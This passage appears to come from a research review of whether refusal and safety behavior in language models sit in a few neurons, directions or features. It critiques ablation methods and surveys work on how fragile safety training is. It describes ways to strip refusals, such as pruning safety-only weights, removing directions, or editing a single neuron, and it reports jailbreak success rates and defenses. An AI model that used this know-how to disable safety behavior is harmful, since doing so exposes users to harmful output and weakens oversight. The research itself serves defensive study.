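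The experiments are better evidence that the features are useful. Training that started from the feature subspace made Gemma-2-9B 7.4 percentage points safer than retraining all its weights did. But none of the baselines built a subspace from neurons' value vectors, so the experiments don't show whether features work better than neurons.

### Small circuits of neurons

Interest in neurons has revived over the past year. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with autoencoders were unfair because they treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neurons, instead of the activations of its hidden units. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits (sets of units that together carry out a task) were about 100 times smaller when built from these activations than from the output coordinates.

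Their main task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "does" and not "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 other pairs, they kept the top-ranked neurons working normally and set the rest to their average activations. They scored the result by

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

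where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb and the baseline has every neuron at its average. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 at baseline and 4.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone, which should bring the preference down to the baseline.

About 200 neurons, selected with a refined attribution method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, scored almost perfectly on both tests, roughly matching autoencoder features. That is 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron active at two token positions counts twice.

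Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruct version answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron that promotes capitals made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

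These results for neurons are impressive, but they concern grammar and geography. Grammatical agreement is also an unusually well-defined behavior, with two possible answers and a rule that decides between them. Refusing a request requires judging what someone wants, and the model can refuse in many ways.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran ten million text passages through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons most influenced each next-word prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They tested the groups on new passages by measuring how much an edit changed the model's next-word probabilities (the KL divergence, where 0 means no change).

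One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On passages ending in "an", silencing the six gave a median change of 4.99. Silencing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four more that are influential on almost any text, gave a median change of only 0.053.

Silencing any one of the six neurons in this group had little effect, although the strongest could produce most of the group's effect alone. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, silencing one particular neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37. So even when a small set of neurons clearly performs a task, the natural unit may be the group.

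Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of passages. Most predictions therefore remain unexplained, though Shilov and colleagues caution that their method may have missed some groups.

The eight categories of behavior that Shilov and colleagues report include common phrases, formatting and grammar, but not refusal, toxicity or bias. Their search was very unlikely to find refusal, because it used a base model and mostly educational, encyclopedic and mathematical text. They speculate that training dedicates small groups of neurons to computations that are frequent and need a precise answer. If so, refusal is unlikely to have such a group, since it is rare in pretraining text and seldom needs a precise answer.

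### One job per neuron

Another defense of the single neuron is that most neurons have one main job. In 2023, short explanations written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 (1.7%) of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that this low share was mostly due to weak tools and older models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

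A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can count as clean and still do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts grew outward from a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might take the neuron for an arbitrary mixture of concepts. He also reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

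*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases.

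A neuron that responds to both computer security and the Bible is easy to describe but awkward to edit, because silencing it would affect questions about both topics. A neuron that promotes "sorry" might contribute to both refusals and ordinary apologies.

These findings also address only half of superposition, namely that one neuron can represent several concepts. Even if every neuron represented only one concept, a concept could still need thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

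In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at a time. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the networks the router chose raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could also tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random text would make a neuron fire.

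The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, extended the first of these measurements to 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This finding is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because predicting a word of ordinary text draws on all the relevant information the model has learned, whereas choosing between "is" and "are" requires only one part of that information. But it shows that a low percentage of active neurons is no reason to expect that only a few neurons are involved in a given behavior.

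None of this work tests refusal. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* comes closest to testing safety behavior. Neurons chosen for what makes them fire and what they add when they do generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons' value vectors steered models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model through further training.

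That makes neurons practical tools, much like the toxic value vector subtracted in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that a model's own refusals come from a few neurons. The value vectors of Chen and colleagues' top safety neurons promote words unrelated to safety, so each of these neurons might have one clear function and still explain nothing about refusal by itself.

### A result that would decide

Researchers have mostly tested these units on different tasks, with neurons doing well on grammar and directions doing well on refusal. A fair comparison would study refusal in one instruct model and search equally well for the relevant neurons, directions and features. It would then measure how many of each are needed both to produce refusals and to prevent them, on kinds of harmful request not used in the search. It would also need to measure the damage to the model's general ability and to its responses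 to harmless requests that look dangerous.

If a few hundred neurons matched the best direction on all of these measures, the single neuron, or at least a small group of neurons, would be a good unit for refusal. If one direction were enough but matching it took tens of thousands of neurons, the direction would be the better unit, and the neurons would only be the parts that write it. Chen and colleagues' results lean toward the second outcome, since they patched 20,000 neurons to recover most of the effect of safety training. Features would be the best unit if intervening on them avoided side effects that interventions on neurons or directions couldn't avoid.

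Each search would also need a control on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. If a unit looks equally meaningful in such a network, its interpretation is not justified.

A smaller experiment could settle part of the question sooner by comparing how the edits Eswar and colleagues already have shift the residual stream. If the edits based on their two lists shift it in the same direction, the lists probably sample the many contributors to one mechanism. If the shifts point in different directions and each still produces refusals, the redundancy is real and changing the unit will not remove it.

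## What silencing a neuron proves

Comparisons of neurons, directions and features depend on experiments that change one of them and measure the effect. An experiment on neurons can show that setting specific neurons to specific values changes a model's answers to the prompts tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often go further and call the edited parts *the* mechanism. That claim would require evidence that the behavior needs those parts and that no others could produce it.

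A drop in refusals after an edit could have several other explanations. The model may still decline, but in different words. It may stop declining but still not give harmful help. The edit may also have disturbed something that most answers depend on, or changed how much other neurons contribute.

### The wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with 2 to 32 billion weights. It counts each output of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer as a neuron, so one hidden unit can count twice. In each model, the team found 48 to 130 neurons, about 0.01% of the total, that affect refusals of harmful text requests. Editing these neurons lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used to find them, and by 2 to 21 points on a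 separate dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

The team counted refusals in two ways. A phrase search looked for stock wording such as "I cannot", and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained substantive harmful content, counting an evasion or a bare warning as a refusal. If the drop in judged refusals divided by the drop in phrase-matched refusals is near 1, the model stopped refusing. If the ratio is near 0, the model mostly stopped using the stock phrases but still declined.

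The table gives five of the ten models. The last column comes from 472 harmful text requests in the team's own benchmark.

| Model | Drop in phrase-matched refusals, Do-Not-Answer (points) | Drop in judged refusals (points) | Ratio | Ratio on the team's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 16.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
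| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Measured by phrase search, the edits to Gemma and Qwen3-VL-2B look equally effective on Do-Not-Answer, but the judged drop was only a tenth as large in Gemma as in Qwen3-VL-2B. The neuron search may have contributed to this discrepancy, because it rated neurons by their effect on the first word of a refusal.

Gemma's ratio was 0.09 on one set of requests and 0.97 on the other, so the ratio isn't a fixed property of the neurons. One possible reason is that the team's benchmark contains only requests that at least eight of the ten models refuse, while Do-Not-Answer may include more questions that a model can deflect with a caution. A ratio above 1, like GLM's 1.88, means judged refusals fell by more than the stock phrases did. This could happen if a model apologizes but then helps.

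*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed refusal features from Gemma-2-9B-IT and found a similar change in wording. In one test with 20 prompts, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% of answers, while deflections, which change the subject or reframe the request, rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of the answers after the removal did neither. With so few prompts, each answer accounts for five percentage points, so the exact shares mean little, but a count of formal refusals alone would have missed the rise in deflections.

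### Refusing less and helping with harm

An answer that doesn't refuse may still be useless to someone with bad intentions. Herring and colleagues found that silencing their selected neurons sharply reduced refusals, as counted by phrase matching, while scores from a judge of harmful content changed by only 6% on average for Llama models and 31% for Qwen models. The edited models may have given vague answers, or they may have tried to help without knowing enough. In either case, the drop in refusals overstates how much more harmful the answers became.

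Herring and colleagues also compared eight instruct models with their base versions, repeating the search in each. They report that changing the selected neurons in base models altered the topic or framing of the text but did not affect refusals. They conclude that safety training turns a structure that already distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts into a gate for refusal.

The comparison is weak because base models seldom refuse. Before the edit, their refusal rates ranged from 2% to 35%, and six of the eight were below 15%. If a model refuses 4 requests out of 100, even a perfect edit can lower the rate by only 4 points. In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, the rate did fall, from 35% to 21%.

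The edits also targeted mostly different neurons in the base and instruct models. In the two pairs for which Herring and colleagues report the overlap, the models shared only 17 and 28 of their top 200 refusal neurons. This is more than chance would produce, but too few to show that the same neurons acquired a new function.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes this as a floor effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no edit could lower its accuracy further. The probability it gave to the correct answers could still fall, which makes probability a better measure near a floor. For base models, the corresponding measure would be the probability of a refusal. Another solution is to try to increase safety instead of reducing it, as Chen and colleagues did when they made base models safer by copying in activations from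 safety-trained ones.

The vision-language team ran into the same problem when it searched for neurons that respond to harmful images. It paired each image with a neutral question, so that only the image could be harmful, and found between 0 and 9 neurons per model. It found none in GLM, but that model had refused only 5.7% of these requests, so there was little to find. The Gemma result is more informative, because the search found no neurons even though phrase matching identified more than 90% of the model's responses as refusals.

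In a test that again paired harmful images with a neutral question, editing the neurons for harmful text lowered refusals by 20 points on average. Editing the visual neurons raised refusals by 5 points on average, with changes ranging from −6.9 to +24 points. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that refusal of harmful text is localized, while refusal of harmful images is diffuse at the level of single neurons.

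Its evidence about directions is less convincing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions associated with harmful text lowered phrase-matched refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. For images, the drop grew from 33 points with five directions to 53 with 50. The team takes the fact that the text effect levels off early as a sign that five directions capture text safety. But 5 points is a small effect, and editing the text neurons lowered phrase-matched refusals by 28 points on Do-Not-Answer. The method may have missed the directions that matter most for text.

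### Activations the network never met in training

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can disrupt the network as well as remove information. During training, later layers adapt to the values the neuron takes. If those values are always far from zero, silencing the neuron gives later layers an input that never occurred in training, and the model's behavior may change for that reason alone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an edit goes. They compare a neuron's activations on two matched statements, one true and one false, and define the dose of an edit as

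λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the new activation, m is the midpoint between the two normal activations, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner (invented values). The midpoint is 4, and for the true statement Δ is −2. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. Setting it to 3 gives −1, which makes the neuron signal "false". Setting it to 0, which is meant to delete the signal, gives −4, so the neuron signals "false" at four times the normal strength.

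Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a clear case of an effect that depended on zeroing. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and measured the margin, which is the correct option's score minus the other option's score. Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

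But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin stayed almost the same. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically deviated by only 0.12 from question to question. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for questions of this form, with no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. Yu and Ananiadou's general neurons, which are active on the marker that opens every text, had a similar role.

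Eswar and colleagues' refusal rows passed layer-matched random controls, but these controls can't rule out this explanation, because most random neurons don't supply such a signal. A better check is to replace the neuron's activation with its average over many texts or its value on another text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements delete what varies between the texts and keep what is constant, and they leave the network closer to its usual states.

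When an edit replaces a neuron's value with its average over a set of texts, the choice of texts determines what the edit removes. If the texts are all harmful requests, a neuron that signals harm has a similar value on each, so the average preserves the signal. An average over harmless requests would remove it. The vision-language team used averages over harmless requests and compared each candidate with 300 control units, but it tested the controls one at a time, so the results don't show what changing a hundred random units together would do.

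### Damage to other abilities

A damaged model can also score well on the wrong test, as some bias benchmarks showed. Researchers can separate damage from a specific effect by comparing an edit's effect on its target task with its effect on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They found the neurons for each task, silenced them, and measured the drop in accuracy on new examples. They compared this with the average drop on the same task after silencing the neurons for each of the other five tasks.

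Li and Subramani found that silencing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than silencing other tasks' neurons, depending on the attribution method. When they silenced whole attention heads and MLP layers instead, the difference was only 0.7 to 5.4 points. Replacing activations with averages led to the same conclusions as zeroing them. Zeroing neurons therefore doesn't always cause general damage, and neurons can be much more task-specific than larger components.

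The neurons also varied greatly between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example and kept those found in at least half of the examples. These were only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. A set of neurons can therefore be important for a task while leaving out most of the neurons a search would pick for any one answer. The six tasks did not include refusal, so a similar test of refusal neurons is still missing.

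Huang's results show why a random control can't replace a test of specificity. Silencing five selected attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the log probability of the correct word in a copying task by 0.412, compared with an average of 0.051 for random heads in the same layers. But silencing them also affected arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the experiment, the extra effect on copying was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.274).

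Huang also found that existing code meant to silence a single head instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads together. None of the five heads that seemed most important with this code were in the top five after Huang corrected it. The same error can occur in studies of neurons if they zero rows of the last MLP matrix, because those rows don't correspond to single neurons.

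### Backups and counterweights

Silencing can also make a neuron look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed an attention layer, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

The vision-language team therefore repeated its search after editing the neurons it had already found. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, successive searches found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first search found only 38% to 78% of the final set. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* describes the neurons found later as backups that the dominant neurons had masked. However, each search could test only a limited number of candidates, so some of the later neurons may be ones that the first search never tested.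 Better evidence for backups would be neurons that have little effect before the first group is edited and a large effect afterward.

Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation for apparent backups. They argue that many of these units were already working against the silenced neuron, and that their opposition shrinks when its signal does. In their account, a unit's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

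contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose defined above, "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the silenced neuron, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to that neuron. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.6. In the unedited model λ is 1, so the unit contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and works against the answer. With the neuron's signal removed, λ is 0 and the unit contributes +0.2. The unit follows the same rule in both states, although someone who compared only these two values might think it had begun to compensate for the silenced neuron.

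Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having four instruct models judge statements as true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 units that these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative γ. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. But the researchers tested only one task with a one-word answer, and they chose units whose output directions involve words about truth or falsity. Compensation in a long refusal might work differently.

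The effect of silencing a neuron combines what the neuron contributed with how the rest of the network responded, so a small effect is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

A large effect doesn't show that the whole set was necessary either. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero could make a model prefer "Simba" to the correct answer, "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

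Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had low confidence (a small margin) but only 4 of 13 where it had high confidence (a large margin), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. If refusal works similarly, many different sets of neurons could reverse a borderline refusal, and reversing one would be weak evidence about which neurons a firm refusal needs.

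### Similar claims about facts and hallucinations

A widely cited 2022 paper similarly argued that a model stores each fact in two to five "knowledge neurons", because silencing them made the model less likely to state the fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those".

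Changing a neuron can shift probabilities by a statistically reliable amount and still leave nearly every answer unchanged. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less probable and most singular words more probable, as one would expect if it stored grammatical number. But editing such neurons reversed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, an earlier evaluation cited by Niu and colleagues found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

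The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often appears before plural nouns but is equally correct before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons track which words tend to occur together rather than store knowledge. A supposed refusal neuron could likewise track words that often appear in harmful requests.

A method that edits MLP weights to change a fact showed similar limits. After an edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The edits changed the model's response to particular wordings, and a researcher who tested only those wordings would have wrongly concluded that the model's knowledge had changed.

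In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons are responsible for hallucinations, or made-up answers. In two models with about 4 billion weights, they trained probes to separate questions a model answered correctly ten times out of ten from those it always got wrong. Each probe selected two to nine neurons, and the AUROC on new questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. Leaving out questions with mixed results made the task easier than detecting hallucinations in ordinary use.

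They then checked whether the choice of neurons was unique. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had activations that correlated above 0.7 with those of a neuron outside the set. Refitting the probe on resampled data gave sets with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.69. A probe that spreads its weight over many neurons ranked at most a quarter of the original selection among its top neurons. The activations evidently contain a usable signal, and many other neurons could be used to detect it, though they might not help produce the behavior.

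Silencing provides little support for the claim. Silencing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop could come from disturbing any neurons in those layers. Cavus and colleagues report the effect as statistically significant, but their test compares the edited model with the original, not with the random control. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If the neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should have raised accuracy, although the probe may also have selected some neurons that indicate correct answers. The study didn't measure general abilities, so it can't rule out wider damage.

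### A checklist for localization claims

*Position* (2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching: that the edited parts include every route to the behavior, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the measurement captures the behavior of interest. Together with the controls above, these suggest some questions to ask of any claim that a few neurons produce a behavior:

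- What counts as a neuron, and how many hidden units does the edit change?
- Did someone judge the content of the answers, or only search for phrases?
- Did the model show the behavior often enough beforehand for a drop to be visible?
- Do average or resampled activations have the same effect as zeros?
- How much does the same edit do to random neurons in the same layers?
- Does the edit affect this behavior much more than unrelated tasks and harmless requests?
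- Does the result hold for new wordings and for prompts from other collections?
- If the paper calls the neurons necessary or unique, did its authors look for backups and for other sets that work?

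## Whether reliance on few neurons makes safety training fragile

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a model stopped refusing after losing about 0.5% of its rows and columns. Such a model might also easily lose its refusals by accident. Companies often fine-tune released models (train them further) for their own tasks, and several research groups have found that this weakens refusals even when the new training data contain nothing harmful.

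Wei and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety training may be fragile because only a few weights serve safety and nothing else, so small changes to the network can undo it. They also suggested that the share of such weights could be used to measure how brittle a model's safety is.

### Weights that serve only safety

Wei and colleagues studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat. They used the gradient method described earlier to give every weight two scores. The safety score estimates how much worse the model would predict its own refusals of harmful requests if the weight were set to zero. The usefulness score estimates the same thing for answers to ordinary instructions.

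The two scores overlap because refusing a request also requires the model to understand it and write a grammatical sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore listed the weights most important for safety and excluded any that were also among the most important for usefulness. Suppose one weight scores 9 for safety and 8 for usefulness, and another scores 6 and 1 (invented values). Only the second stays on the list. The first scores higher for safety, but removing it from the model would damage almost everything the model does.

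When Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, the attack success rate rose from near 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. When they skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model also lost its safety, but accuracy fell to about 0.35.

Three of the six tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The model with an accuracy of 0.35 was therefore no better than guessing, and its lack of refusals is not evidence about safety specifically. The main result is also a little less impressive against this baseline, because a drop from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. A related experiment by Wei and colleagues avoids this problem. It removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead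 of individual weights, and in one case accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the attack success rate rose to 0.71 on plain requests and above 0.9 under two kinds of attack.

Later work went further, and Eswar and colleagues cite a study that reduced refusal to a single sufficient MLP neuron.

These results matter most for open models, because anyone who has the weights can delete some of them. They don't yet explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, since fine-tuning doesn't delete weights or target particular ones.

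### Freezing the safety weights

If fine-tuning damages safety by changing the safety weights, freezing those weights should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and let the rest change. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning.

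| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With 100 fine-tuning examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered only from 94% to 89%. The test had 100 requests, so the difference is five answers and could be chance. Freezing clearly helped only against the mildest fine-tuning, and even then the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

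The fragility must therefore come from something other than changes to the frozen weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the existing safety mechanism. Suppose the frozen weights push toward refusing a request with a strength of 6, and the rest of the model pushes toward answering it with a strength of 4. Fine-tuning can make the model answer by raising the 4 to 7. It can also change the inputs to the frozen weights, just as DPO changed the inputs to the toxic neurons in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2.

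### A result in favor of freezing

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They worked with whole units, including MLP neurons and the matching channels in attention, and scored each one by

importance = (variance of the unit's activation) × (squared length of its outgoing weights)

A unit with a large but constant activation scores zero, because its contribution doesn't depend on the text. Li and Kim computed this score once on safety data and once on general data, then sorted the units by whether they matter only for safety, only for usefulness, for both, or for neither. The safety-only units made up 1.3% to 1.4% of the total. Removing them from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%. This agrees well with Wei and colleagues' main finding.

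They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. In one version, they froze the safety-only units and the most important of the shared ones, about 7.5% of all units. In another, they froze all the safety-only and shared units, which in Llama-2 is more than 70%. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the models' answers to harmful requests as highly harmful.

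| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | 7.5% frozen | All safety and shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing 7.5% of the units prevented about half of the damage in Llama-2, but only about a fifth to a quarter of it in Llama-3. Li and Kim also froze Llama-3's first 12 blocks because they lacked computing power. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as long, so that these models learned the new data at least as well as the others. Slower learning therefore doesn't explain the protection.

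Li and Kim disagree with Wei and colleagues less than it seems, because the fine-tuning in the two studies did very different amounts of damage. Both groups trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, tested it with requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and counted refusals by searching for phrases. With nothing frozen, Li and Kim's model reached an attack success rate of 5.3%, while Wei and colleagues' reached 94% after 100 examples. Freezing also helped in Wei and colleagues' study when the damage was milder. The choice of what to freeze may also matter. Li and Kim froze whole units, whereas Wei and colleagues froze individual weights scattered through the matrices, so the unfrozen weights around them could still change what almost any neuron did.

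Li and Kim also sorted the units again after fine-tuning on Dolly. More than half of the safety-only units had become shared, and some shared units now mattered only for usefulness. They conclude that a model learns a new task partly by taking over units that had served safety. But units near the border between two groups would change labels after almost any training, so some of these changes may mean little.

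To show that they had frozen the right units, the researchers compared their method with fine-tuning methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. Those methods damaged safety more than ordinary fine-tuning did, so limiting how much of a model can change doesn't by itself protect safety. Freezing a random 7.5% of the units would have been a more direct comparison.

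Later researchers have mostly agreed with Wei and colleagues. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that freezing safety neurons doesn't generally prevent the damage from fine-tuning. It also describes other defenses, such as limiting the direction of each training update or choosing training examples that do less harm.

### Other reasons safety might be fragile

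Safety training may be fragile because it mainly affects the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that a safety-trained model differs from one without safety training mostly in the first few tokens it writes, and that the difference fades as the answer gets longer. If fine-tuning makes the model slightly more likely to open with "Sure" than with "I can't", little steers the rest of the answer back to a refusal. This weakness would exist however many neurons refusal depended on. The proposed remedies, which don't involve neurons either, include training models to recover after a bad opening and limiting how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens.

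*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the weakness near the model's output, in a mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3 on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 75.4%. Two versions with extra safety training, which had refused every harmful request before the fine-tuning, reached 85.7% and 59.6%. The same fine-tuning did much less damage to what the models had recently learned from science questions and news articles.

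That contrast is evidence against the simplest explanation, that fine-tuning erases whatever a model learned last. But the cause isn't necessarily a special mechanism. Whether a model refuses can depend on one early choice between an opening that refuses and one that complies, so a small shift in probability can change the whole answer. A similar shift wouldn't change the answer to a science question unless the model was already unsure of it.

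Safety training would also be fragile if its effect were spread across many neurons and the helpful shifts only slightly outweighed the harmful ones, as Yang and colleagues found for DPO and toxicity. Later training would then have to reverse only a few of the helpful shifts. In the earlier invented example, reversing the shifts of just 3,000 of the 53,000 helpful neurons would cancel the benefit. So the ease of undoing safety training doesn't show whether it depends on a few neurons or on many.

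### Training only the safety neurons

Knowing where the safety neurons are might still help developers protect a model, even if it doesn't explain the fragility. Zhao and colleagues tested this with SN-Tune, which trains only the rows and columns they had identified as safety neurons, about 0.5% of the total. They trained on 50 examples of refusals, using each one once.

The harmful score below is the average attack success rate over plain harmful requests and jailbreaks written by three automated methods. The comparison is with circuit breakers, an earlier defense that trains a model to interrupt itself when it starts to produce harmful text.

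| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 98.8 | 90.5 | 5.3 |

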